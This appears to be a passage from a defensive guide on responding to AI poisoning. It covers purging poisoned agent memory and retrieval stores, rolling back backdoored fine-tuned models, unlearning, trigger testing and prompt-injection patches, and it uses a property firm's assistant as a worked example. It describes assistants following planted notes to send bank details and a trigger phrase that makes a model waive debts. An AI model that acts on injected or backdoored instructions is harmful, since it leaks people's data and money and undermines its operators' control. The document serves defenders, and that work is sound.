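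CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with management approval at the main steps and closer monitoring throughout. The firm might first reconnect the tenant database, then let the assistant email colleagues, and finally let it email outsiders, with approval required for attachments. Microsoft calls for a watch period after each stage of the response, with varied tests. If the assistant tries to contact the attacker's address during one of these periods, the firm can withdraw the most recently restored permission without shutting down the rest.

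## Removing poisoned entries from document stores and agent memory

Suppose the property management firm finds out why its assistant tried to send bank details while working for an employee who never received the roofing contractor's email. The assistant had read the email in a colleague's session and saved a note to the office's shared memory. The note gives the attacker's address as the place to send tenants' payment details. The firm has blocked the sender and withdrawn the email, but the assistant will keep retrieving the note until someone removes it.

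### How a search brings up a planted text

A retrieval store searches by meaning. An embedding model turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the software does the same to the question, finds the few stored vectors closest to it and passes their texts to the language model.

A common measure of closeness is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If a question about expense limits has the vector (0.9, 0.1), a wiki page on expenses at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and a page on parking at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. The score doesn't depend on who wrote a page or whether it is true. An attacker who can guess the question can write a text that scores higher than the genuine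 page, for instance by repeating the question in it.

Many agent memories use the same kind of search, but the agent writes the entries itself. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how memory software such as mem0 does this. The software retrieves memories related to the latest messages and gives both to a language model, which writes new memories. Later sessions retrieve those memories and use them to write more.

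*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a temporary instruction becomes permanent. An attacker puts payment instructions in a supplier's PDF, marked as valid until 30 June. An agent reads the PDF on 30 May and saves the instructions as a supplier preference without the end date. On 13 July it pays an invoice into the wrong account.

### How well poisoning works

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was the first study of this attack on retrieval stores. With five planted texts per question in a store of millions, the system gave the attacker's answer 90% of the time. A large store offers little protection because the planted texts only have to outrank the few legitimate texts on the same subject. If the system retrieves five texts per question, five planted ones can fill every place. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker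 to one text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

Chen and colleagues tested memory with newer models, including GPT-5.5. They ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In each case, hostile content reached the agent during an ordinary task, and a later task gave the agent a chance to act on it. The hostile content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, the agent later recalled it in 76.1%, and the attack ended in a recorded harmful action in 50.3%. Most attacks that failed after recall did so because the agent did not follow the retrieved entry. GPT-5.5 was not reliably safer than the other models. When the OpenClaw agent used its built-in memory, 57.1% of attacks succeeded with GPT-5.5, compared with 41.3% with MiniMax-M3. These figures come from one run per case and apply only when the attacker's content has already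 reached the agent.

Legitimate businesses already try to plant memories in AI assistants as advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links in email traffic over 60 days. The prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools let any website owner add such a button. Microsoft did not report how many assistants saved the recommendation, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

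Microsoft advises finding affected staff by searching emails, chat messages and click records for AI assistant links with prompts that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A match doesn't prove that the assistant saved anything, so someone still has to check its saved memories. Microsoft's sample searches cover at most the past 30 days, so they can miss links that planted recommendations earlier.

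### The clean-up in order

The same sequence works for a retrieval store and for agent memory:

1. Copy the whole store, with its index and change history, and keep the copy where no agent can search it.
2. Stop new writes. Otherwise the assistant may retrieve a poisoned note and write more notes from it during the clean-up. Scheduled imports have to stop too.
3. Use the retrieval logs to find the records behind each bad answer or action.
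4. Quarantine those records.
5. Have a person review each one, looking at where it came from as well as what it says.
6. Delete the confirmed ones along with anything the system derived from them, and release the rest.
7. Rebuild the index from the remaining texts. Some systems only mark a vector as deleted and leave it in the index file.
8. Replay the affected queries and compare the new answers with the old ones.

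At the firm, the log might list twelve notes that the assistant retrieved before it tried to send the bank details. If eleven of them also appear in dozens of sessions where nothing went wrong, the twelfth is the main suspect. The other eleven could still be harmful, because a poisoned note about payments may have no effect when the question is about parking.

Good evidence supports the last step. *MemPoison* (2026) deleted a known poisoned entry from memory and reran the search and the answer. More than 90% of the answers that the poison had corrupted returned to the clean version. An operator who skips this replay won't know which answers didn't. The replay should run several times per query, on a test copy that can't send email or make payments. It can't reverse a payment the agent has already made, and someone still has to contact the people who relied on the old answers.

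### CoSAI's playbooks for retrieval and memory

CoSAI has separate playbooks for a poisoned retrieval store and for memory injection.

| Stage | Retrieval poisoning | Memory injection |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Check new tags on stored items | Check new memory entries for odd or repeated reasoning |
| Contain | Take the item out of the index temporarily | Suspend access to that part of memory and isolate the session |
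| Alert | The team that maintains the tags | The AI security team, with a memory snapshot, logs and the attacker's suspected queries |
| Review | A person removes, revises or approves the tags | Analysts compare the entry with earlier harmless ones |
| Repair | Recompute the vectors and refresh the index | Delete or relabel entries, and reset or retrain the agent if its planning has changed |

The playbooks differ because they are based on different attacks. The retrieval playbook follows research on recommendation systems, where an attacker changes only the tags on a product. The product is genuine, so it can return to the index once someone has corrected its tags. A document that the attacker wrote from scratch has nothing worth restoring. In the memory attack, the attacker only chats with the agent, and the agent writes the harmful entry itself. The entry's recorded author is the agent,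 so analysts need the conversation that led to the entry.

CoSAI's memory playbook has no step for rebuilding the search index, although memory that is searched by vector has one. A third playbook, for attacks on memory and retrieval together, includes that step. None of the three has a step for stopping all new writes to the store, searching for derived copies or replaying old queries, though the framework elsewhere recommends trying to reproduce the attack after a repair. All three end if an automatic detector finds nothing, as does CoSAI's prompt injection playbook, so an operator who starts with only a wrong answer needs another way to find the poisoned record.

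### Tracing a wrong answer to the documents behind it

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a tool for tracing a wrong answer to the poisoned texts behind it. It needs the user's question and the wrong answer, which usually come from a complaint. Suppose an assistant gives staff an expense limit of £500 when the real one is £50. RAGForensics retrieves the five texts closest to the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one encourages the answer £500, regardless of whether that answer is correct. It sets aside the texts that do and searches again, which brings up the next closest texts. It stops when the model flags none of the five.

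The researchers tested RAGForensics against three attacks on three public collections of questions, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. It did about as well when they planted 40 texts per question instead of five. When they disguised the planted texts, for example by including the correct answer, the worst miss rate rose only to 4.7%.

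RAGForensics can't trace an attack that aims at random errors instead of one chosen answer, because the wrong answer then gives too little indication of which text caused it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, reports that the tool also fails when an attacker deliberately hides the connection between the planted text and the answer. This problem is more serious than the original tests with disguised text suggested.

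Their replacement, RAGOrigin, relies less on what a text appears to say. It ranks the store by closeness to the question and divides the ranking into groups as large as a normal search result. It then has the system answer the question from each group in turn, and stops when enough groups have produced a different answer from the wrong one. This narrows millions of texts to a short list. Each text on the list gets a score that averages three measures:

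- how close its vector is to the question's
- how well its meaning matches the question
- how much it raises the chance of the wrong answer

A clustering method splits the scores into a poisoned group and a harmless one, so nobody has to choose a threshold. The researchers tested it on fifteen attacks and seven datasets, one with 16.7 million texts, and report high accuracy throughout, including against three attacks they designed to evade it.

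Both tools depend on honest complaints. If someone reports the true limit of £50 as an error, RAGForensics will look for texts that support £50 and flag the genuine policy page. An attacker could use false complaints to get accurate documents deleted, which is a good reason to quarantine flagged texts until a person has read them. Even an honest complaint may be about an ordinary mistake by the model. To check, the operator can remove the flagged texts and ask the question again. If the answer is still £500, poisoning probably wasn't the cause.

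### Finding poisoned memories by their source

For memory, the record of where an entry came from can be more useful than its content. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory, includes a test called PurgeBench, which plants 30 poisoned entries in a store and compares seven clean-up procedures. The score combines the share of poison removed (E), the share of useful information kept (U) and resistance to the poison's return (R):

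score = R × 2EU / (E + U)

Doing nothing scores zero because E is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because U is zero. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best result. A set of content detectors scored only 0.036 because the planted entries were plausible false statements. The benchmark is small and comes from the developer of the format under test, but the gap between these two scores is large.

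When poison shared an entry with a true fact, no automatic procedure could remove the poison without destroying the fact. For example, a note might correctly record the date of a boiler service and then add the attacker's address. The developer's recovery tool quarantines such entries for a person to edit.

Deletion by source also depends on recording each entry's source accurately. At the property firm, the assistant wrote the hostile note while reading an email from outside the firm. If the memory system recorded only the assistant as the source, deletion by source would leave the note in place, because the firm trusts the assistant. The record has to include the outside email as well.

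### Copies that survive deletion

Once an assistant has used a note, it may have copied parts of that note into others. In one run described in *Forget the Lineage*, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages. A weekly summary at the firm could still contain the attacker's address long after someone deletes the original note. The deleted text can also remain in unused parts of the database, in index files and in backups. Version 2.2.1 of mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. An agent may never search these places, but restoring an old backup would let it retrieve the note again.

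*MemCut* (2026) measured how much information survives deletion from an assistant's memory, using 456 facts that a user might want forgotten. It deleted the entry in which the user had disclosed each fact and any entries derived from it. The assistant then answered fewer questions about the facts, but a model given the related entries still in the store could recover 85 to 99% of them. Searching for related entries and deleting up to ten still left 48 to 86% recoverable. Much of the recoverable information came from other messages that implied the same fact. A planted falsehood probably leaves fewer such traces than a fact about someone's life, which tends to come up repeatedly. Even so, an assistant that no longer mentions the attacker's address may still have it in memory.

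Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *MEMOREPAIR* that in six existing memory systems, 69.8 to 94.3% of the summaries, stored tool results and learned procedures derived from a source remained available after that source became invalid. Their method withdraws the source and everything derived from it at once. It then rebuilds the derived items from sources that are still valid, and returns each one to use only after a check. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a similar repair for summaries.

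This method left no affected item available, but that result follows from the assumption that the system had recorded every derivation. After deletions, the method restored only 22.4% of the withdrawn items it tried to repair on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. Repairs often failed because an item could not be rebuilt without the deleted source.

Deleting messages also erases memories derived from them, and the number lost depends on how the system writes its memories. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with a system that records every message the model could see when it wrote a memory as a source of that memory. When the model summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and a score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it worked from four messages at a time, the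 same deletion erased 3.8% of the derived memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. Operators who expect to clean up after attacks therefore have a reason to have the model write memories from a few messages at a time from the start.

Other agents may also have copies. The survey cites an experimental attack in which email assistants took in a hostile text and passed it on to their users' contacts. In another experiment, researchers gave agents harmful goals and turned off their memory, and some agents passed the goals to later ones through shared files. The search for copies therefore has to include files that the agent wrote. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) measures spread as the share of other agents whose prompts included at least one poisoned entry. Operators can calculate this share from their own retrieval logs. They also need to restart open sessions, because a plan that the agent made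 before the clean-up may still contain the attacker's instruction.

### Selective deletion or a reset to a clean date

The alternative to finding every bad entry is to restore a copy of the store from before the attack. Suppose the firm has a copy of its shared memory from 1 June. The hostile email arrived on 10 June, and the firm stopped new writes on 24 June. The assistant wrote 400 notes between 1 and 24 June, 120 of them before the email arrived. Of the other 280, one is the hostile note, 11 repeat part of it and 268 are harmless. Assume selective deletion removes nine of the 12 bad notes and, by mistake, five harmless ones.

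| Method | Bad notes left | Harmless notes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Selective deletion | 3 | 5 |
| Reset to 1 June | 0 | 388 |
| Reset to 1 June, then restore the notes from before 10 June | 0 | 268 |

The third method is clearly better than a plain reset if the firm knows when the attack began. Staff could also review the 280 later notes and restore the good ones. At a minute each, this would take four hours and 40 minutes, and a tired reviewer might let a bad note back in.

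A reset also reverses legitimate changes. If a tenant asked the firm on 5 June to erase a phone number, the copy from 1 June still contains it. The survey therefore defines a proper rollback as one that applies later deletions and access restrictions to the restored copy. A reset also fails if the restored copy was made after the poisoning. A dormant note that an attacker planted in May would still be in the 1 June copy.

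Selective deletion is harder than the example makes it look, at least when an agent does it. Chen and colleagues gave agents a general request to clean up their own poisoned memories, without identifying the poison. The agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases, but removed it while keeping every necessary harmless memory in only 56.1%. This rate of complete success ranged from 21.2% to 93.3%, and both extremes used the same memory system, A-MEM, with different agent software and models. People with good logs should do better than an agent with a vague request, but an operator relying on an agent should first test its exact combination of memory system, agent software and model.

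Resetting the memory and restoring the notes from before 10 June is safer for the firm, because three remaining bad notes could each cause another leak, while staff can probably rewrite most of the 268 lost ones. A reset would be a poor choice for an assistant whose memory holds months of a patient's treatment history. A retrieval store is often easier to reset than a memory because its documents usually exist elsewhere. The operator can empty the store and import the originals again, provided someone has removed the planted page first.

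## Containing poisoned training data and the models trained on it

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016, was an early case of a system that learned from hostile input. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes how Tay used people's replies to refine its conversational model. Some users steered it towards abuse, and it was soon posting racist and sexist messages. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours and said it would bring the chatbot back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

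Shutting Tay down stopped both its input and its output before anyone had to work out what it had learned. Neowin reports that users could tell Tay to repeat their words, so some of the worst tweets may have involved no learning. A developer can remove a repeat function, but that leaves any learned behavior in the model. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter on 30 March while testing it, and that it posted tweets about drugs before Microsoft shut it down again. Responders should keep a withdrawn model disconnected from the public service.

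### Why deleting the data is not enough

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to bring its output closer to the training examples. The finished model no longer needs the examples, so deleting a poisoned one doesn't change the weights. Deleting a document from a retrieval store, however, keeps it out of the next prompt.

Suppose the property management firm also runs a small model that drafts replies to tenants. Every month the firm trains it further on a small, specialised dataset (fine-tuning). Staff supply most of the examples and an outside contractor the rest. The contractor's April batch contains 2,000 examples, 300 of them planted by someone there. In each planted example, the tenant's message contains a certain phrase and the reply waives the tenant's arrears. The phrase is the trigger for a backdoor, and the firm's usual checks find nothing because they don't include it.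 The firm learns of the problem in July, when an accountant asks about three waived debts.

### How few examples an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much poisoned data it takes to attack larger models. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger.

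The researchers then had each model continue ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and measured the output's perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

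Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and more complicated backdoors, such as an agent that leaks files in certain situations, may need more examples. The study also used only models that are small by current standards, and it didn't test whether its backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. An operator therefore shouldn't treat 250 poisoned documents as a safe limit or assume that they would backdoor any model, but the study does show that even a tiny percentage of poisoned data can be dangerous.

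### What the CoSAI playbook leaves out

The firm has to stop taking in data, return to an earlier model, identify the poisoned examples, retrain without them and test for the trigger. CoSAI's playbook for poisoned training data covers only part of identifying the poisoned examples. In it, a program scans the dataset for unusual labels or shifts in distribution, and a person reviews the anomaly scores.

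The sample ends whether or not the reviewer finds poison. It includes an anomaly threshold of 0.85 with no explanation of where the number comes from, and it doesn't cover what to do with a model already trained on the data. Other parts of the framework list rollback, removal of poisoned data and retraining, in a few words each. I also doubt the scan would catch a careful attack, because a few hundred well-written examples hardly change the distribution of a large dataset.

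### Freezing the intake

The firm should first stop the monthly training job and the contractor's deliveries. If it saves conversations or user ratings for later training, it has to stop adding them to the training data too, because anyone who can chat with the system can add to that data. CoSAI wants operators to be able to track which user inputs end up in a training set. The firm has to keep the suspect data available for the investigation.

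The freeze should also cover the suspect model's own output. If staff approved some of its drafts in May and the firm used them as training examples in June, the June data may contain examples of waived debts that the contractor didn't write.

### Returning to an earlier model

The firm needs the last model from before the poison arrived, which may be much older than the last model from before anyone noticed.

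| Model | How the firm made it | Suitable for rollback? |
|---|---|---|
| March | Fine-tuned before the April batch arrived | Yes, unless an earlier batch was also bad |
| April | March model, further trained on the poisoned batch | No |
| May | April model, further trained on new examples | No |
| June | May model, further trained on new examples | No |

The May and June models were trained from April's weights, so they may contain the backdoor even if all their new training examples are harmless. For the same reason, the firm can't repair the June model by redoing only the last round of training and has to start again from the March model.

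To choose correctly, the firm needs provenance records. These should list the starting weights and dataset files used for each model, along with who supplied each file, when it arrived and who has changed it since. The firm also needs the old weights, which many teams delete to save space.

File hashes show whether a stored copy is still the original. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character in the file produces a different one. The firm computes a hash when it stores each dataset or set of weights, and keeps the hashes where people who can edit the files can't change them. Before restoring a file, it computes the hash again and compares the two. A match means nobody has altered the file since the firm recorded the first hash, but the file could have been poisoned before then. The contractor's April batch would pass, because it was already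 poisoned when the firm received it.

If the records are missing, the safest choice is usually the provider's model without the firm's fine-tuning. Its drafts will be more generic, and staff will have to correct more of them.

### Tracing the behaviour to its examples

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to trace one wrong output back to the poisoned data behind it. The tool groups the training examples by their effect on the model's weights. It then approximately removes one group's influence and checks whether the model still makes the mistake. If it does, the attack didn't depend on that group, so the tool sets the group aside. It repeats this until only the examples responsible for the attack remain.

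Searching in groups makes sense because a single poisoned example usually has little effect. Influence functions, an older technique, estimate the effect of each example separately. On a small image dataset, their precision (the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples found) were both below 69%. On a larger dataset, the computation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics cards. Shan and colleagues' tool had precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8% across six kinds of attack.

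Attackers who tried to evade the tool mostly weakened their own attacks. In one test, as the researchers made poisoned images more like clean ones, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the tool's precision was still 95.9%.

These tests used models that classify images or malware, not language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) is closer to the firm's situation because it fine-tuned language models, using 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. Its method found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on gradients, the adjustments that each example makes to the weights, did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

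A trigger can also be harmful in one context and harmless in another. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests this with examples that contain the same triggers but keep the correct answers. A search for the trigger would flag these too, so an attribution method has to tell them apart from the poison. The paper argues that the result depends heavily on how the investigator specifies the behaviour to be explained. At the firm, "waives the arrears when the phrase is present" is probably a better target than "waives the arrears", because staff sometimes waive arrears for good reasons.

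Other researchers have applied traceback in new settings. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) compares traceback methods for code-completion models. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) look for malicious participants when many parties train a shared model on their own data.

Traceback requires a known bad output and, in Shan and colleagues' design, the complete training set. It identifies the poisoned examples, but the firm needs provenance records to connect them to a supplier. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could stage an incident to frame a supplier, so a person should check the evidence before the firm accuses one.

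### Retraining when some poison remains

Retraining without the poisoned data removes its influence completely only if the operator has found all of it. In one experiment in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated examples made up 1% of the training set, and removing 80% of them before retraining wasn't enough to undo the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that the unidentified poison puts the trigger into the new model.

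The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that a partial clean-up can leave enough poisoned documents to create a backdoor. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents and a clean-up finds 70% of them, 300 remain, which is more than the simple backdoor in their experiments needed.

The firm can avoid having to find every poisoned example by returning to the March model and retraining it on the staff's examples alone, leaving out the contractor's entire April batch and any examples based on the suspect model's drafts. This discards 1,700 harmless examples, but I think it is clearly worth it. The firm should also leave out the contractor's earlier batches until someone has checked them, which may mean starting from a model older than the March one.

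A model provider has a much harder choice. It can't discard the open web, and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the computing cost of one large training run at up to hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of certain training examples from a model without retraining it from scratch. Some methods continue training on the remaining data. Others reverse the training steps for the unwanted examples or weaken the weights that matter most to those examples.

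*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters. The conditions were generous, because each method was given every poisoned example and allowed up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. No method consistently matched retraining at removing the effects of the poisoned data.

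The table shows some of their results for an attack that lowers an image classifier's overall accuracy, with 1,250 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000.

| Treatment | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Reversing the training steps | 10.0% |
| Retraining only the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| SCRUB, which trains a new model partly to imitate the old one | 84.2% |
| Continued training on the clean images | 86.7% |
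| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% |

The first method made the model useless, since 10% accuracy on ten classes of image is no better than guessing. Continued training worked almost as well as full retraining in this test, but it typically failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs. None of the methods tested on GPT-2 removed a backdoor triggered by a word in a film review.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps than an unlearning method can practically take. Poisoned examples also move the weights almost at right angles to the direction in which clean data moves them, so training on more clean data hardly moves the weights back.

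Unlearning sometimes works. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poison, too little for retraining to work. Schoepf and Foster improved the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But Pawelczyk and colleagues included the original version among the eight methods they tested, and it didn't remove their targeted poison. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varies a lot with the type of attack and its setting.

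It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. Most of the methods in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study did well on a standard test of whether the model still treats the deleted examples as familiar, but a more sensitive test showed that the poison's influence remained. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that evaluations can overstate or understate how well unlearning worked, partly because some teach the model the deleted information again. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* adds that standard benchmarks can give a false sense of progress. I would use unlearning only as a stopgap for a provider that can't retrain soon, and I would keep the same restrictions on the model.

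### Adding clean data

Clean examples are often easy to get, but diluting poisoned training data with them can make some poison stronger, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*.

Researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name Michael, and never when it contained another name.

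The likely reason is that the clean lists supply a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can attach the habit of answering in German to either one. It favours the task, and nothing shows in ordinary conversation because nobody is asking for numbers. Clean lists without the name rule out the task, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the share of the habit that appears when the trigger is present:

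L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

In this formula, p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attach the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The paper uses illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c. With those values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. Adding unrelated clean data leaves L at 0.03, regardless of the amount.

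The experiments mostly agree. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions brought the German answers down to 0%. In another experiment, the poison was answers that cheated on simple tasks, under a system prompt that asked for cheating. Even general instruction data raised the rate of harmful answers there, from 6.7% to 9.7%, though clean answers to similar tasks raised it more, to 15.7%.

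A batch of training data can therefore pass a safety check and still do harm. If the firm trained a test model on the contractor's batch alone and saw nothing wrong, it might put the batch back among thousands of similar clean replies. That mixture is the most likely to bring out this kind of backdoor, so the firm should test the batch as part of the full dataset.

Clarke and colleagues mainly fine-tuned two small language models and didn't test pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Their poison also had little or no effect by itself, unlike the gibberish backdoor. When Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor and then trained only on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. This is compatible with Clarke and colleagues' result, because they mixed the data instead of adding clean text afterwards. But how quickly the backdoor weakened depended on how the researchers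 had mixed in the poison, which an operator wouldn't know.

### Testing for the trigger

The firm can recover the phrase from the three messages that led to waived debts. It should then send the retrained model and the March model the same varied messages, some with the exact phrase, some with altered versions of it and some without it, and compare the responses. Altered versions are worth trying because some backdoors also respond to phrases that resemble the trigger. In Clarke and colleagues' cheating experiment, a prompt that only resembled the trigger still produced harmful answers 9.5% of the time. The backdoors in Souly and colleagues' study rarely responded to similar triggers, so a tester with a slightly wrong phrase might miss them.

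When nobody knows the trigger, testers can try to reconstruct it from the model, which *Delta-Influence* (2024) lists among the common defences. Shan and colleagues tried one such tool, Neural Cleanse, on four backdoors. It recovered the trigger for two but found none for the other two, one that used physical objects and one in a malware detector. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model is clean.

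Testers should repeat the checks after every later deletion. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attack in which the planted examples have almost no effect until the attacker has some of them removed, for instance through a privacy request. Deleting only part of a suspicious batch could also trigger the attack.

### When only the provider can retrain

Many operators use a model through an API and never see its weights or most of its training data. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the soundness of the base model, and operators for prompts, filtering and monitoring. An operator can still narrow down the cause by sending the trigger to the provider's standard model, without its own system prompt, documents or fine-tuning. If the standard model behaves normally, the poison is probably in something the operator added.

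Fine-tuning through an API is a likely source of the poisoning, since Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors in GPT-3.5-turbo that way. If the poisoning happened there, the operator can stop using the fine-tuned model and fine-tune the standard model again on a clean dataset, without the provider having to retrain anything.

If the standard model also responds to the trigger, the operator can switch to an earlier version that doesn't, if the provider still offers one. It can also filter the known phrase out of incoming messages and take away the actions that the backdoor exploits. At the firm, for example, no draft could waive a debt without an accountant's signature. Before switching, the operator should save the exact prompts, outputs, times and model version, because the provider needs them to reproduce the problem.

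Switching to another provider's model may solve the problem faster, but the new model needs the same trigger test because more than one provider could have trained on the same poisoned web page.

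## Patching the system and testing the patch

The property management firm has deleted the hostile note from its assistant's memory, but the assistant would probably follow the same instruction if it arrived in a new email. The firm needs a patch, a change that makes the attack fail the next time someone tries it. No patch makes a language model immune to injection, so the firm has to choose between narrow fixes that take minutes and broader ones that take weeks.

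### Five kinds of patch

| Patch | Rough time to apply | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration change or regular expression | Minutes to hours | One wording, or every use of one function | Other wordings, or other functions |
| Revised prompt | Hours | Attacks like those the prompt describes | Attacks that talk the model into an exception |
| Retrained classifier | A day or more | Variants of the attacks it trained on | Unfamiliar methods |
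| Retrained model | Weeks | Many attacks, in every product that uses the model | Methods the training didn't cover |
| Changed design | Weeks to months | Actions that the new design rules out, whatever the model reads | Harm through actions it still permits |

The firm could block the attacker's address within ten minutes and revise the assistant's prompt the same afternoon. It rents its model, so it would have to wait for the provider to do any retraining.

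A configuration change that removes a whole function can block more attacks than a regular expression. *Trust No AI* (2024), which covers several such fixes, reports that Amazon closed a route for leaking data from its Amazon Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links. If the link never appears, the wording of the injection doesn't matter, but honest users lose their links too.

Changing the design takes longer, but it can also rule out an action however an attacker words the injection, which a detector can't guarantee. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that rewrites injections until they get past the defence being tested. If an operator retrains a detector on those injections, the benchmark repeats the process on the retrained detector. The most robust defences in its tests were CaMeL and ROPE, two designs that restrict where each argument of a tool call may come from.

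In CaMeL, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model with no tools reads the outside text. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 1.7%, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 57.7%.

At the property firm, a similar rule would let the assistant send email only to an address that the user typed or that is already in the address book. The assistant could then not send bank details to any other address on its own, even if the roofing contractor's email contained instructions to do so. Staff would have to approve each reply to a new address by hand.

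### Google's cycle for Gemini in Workspace

Most large providers combine several kinds of patch. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google does this for Gemini in Workspace, its office suite. The account, published on 2 April, amounts to a cycle of six steps:

1. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attack software, outside researchers whom it pays for reports, and public disclosures.
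2. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, record its technique and impact, and assign it to an owner in a central catalogue.
3. A tool called Simula generates variants of the attack.
4. For an immediate threat, engineers change a setting or add a regular expression. A central policy engine controls when users must confirm an action, how the system cleans web addresses and which tools may run in sequence.
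5. Engineers retrain the classifiers on some of the variants and keep the rest for testing. They also revise the prompts of the language models that act as defences, and use the attacks to train Gemini itself.
6. Google runs simulated attacks against Gmail, Docs and other apps, once with the new defence and once without it.

The fourth step buys time for the fifth, because it can stop copies of the attack while a classifier trains.

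The comparison in the last step separates the patch's effect from that of other defences. Suppose 40 of 1,000 simulated attacks succeed without a new filter and 30 succeed with it. The system blocks 97% of attacks with the filter in place, but the filter accounts for only ten of the blocked attacks. The firm can make the same comparison on a test copy of its assistant, using the contractor's email and a few dozen rewritten versions of it.

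Gavish reports that the process has reduced attacks on Gemini but gives no success rates from before or after. The post's only figure is a 75% increase in Google's generation of synthetic test data, which doesn't measure how well users are protected.

Testing a classifier on variants from the tool that wrote its training data also has a weakness, because the classifier may learn patterns specific to that tool and do worse on attacks written by people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which draws on experience with deployed jailbreak filters, warns that synthetic tests alone can lead developers to overfit to a limited set of cases, and recommends regular attacks by human testers as well. It also found that ordinary bugs in the surrounding software could let jailbreaks through no matter how good the classifier was. Google's tests on complete apps could catch such bugs, which a test of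 the classifier alone would miss.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

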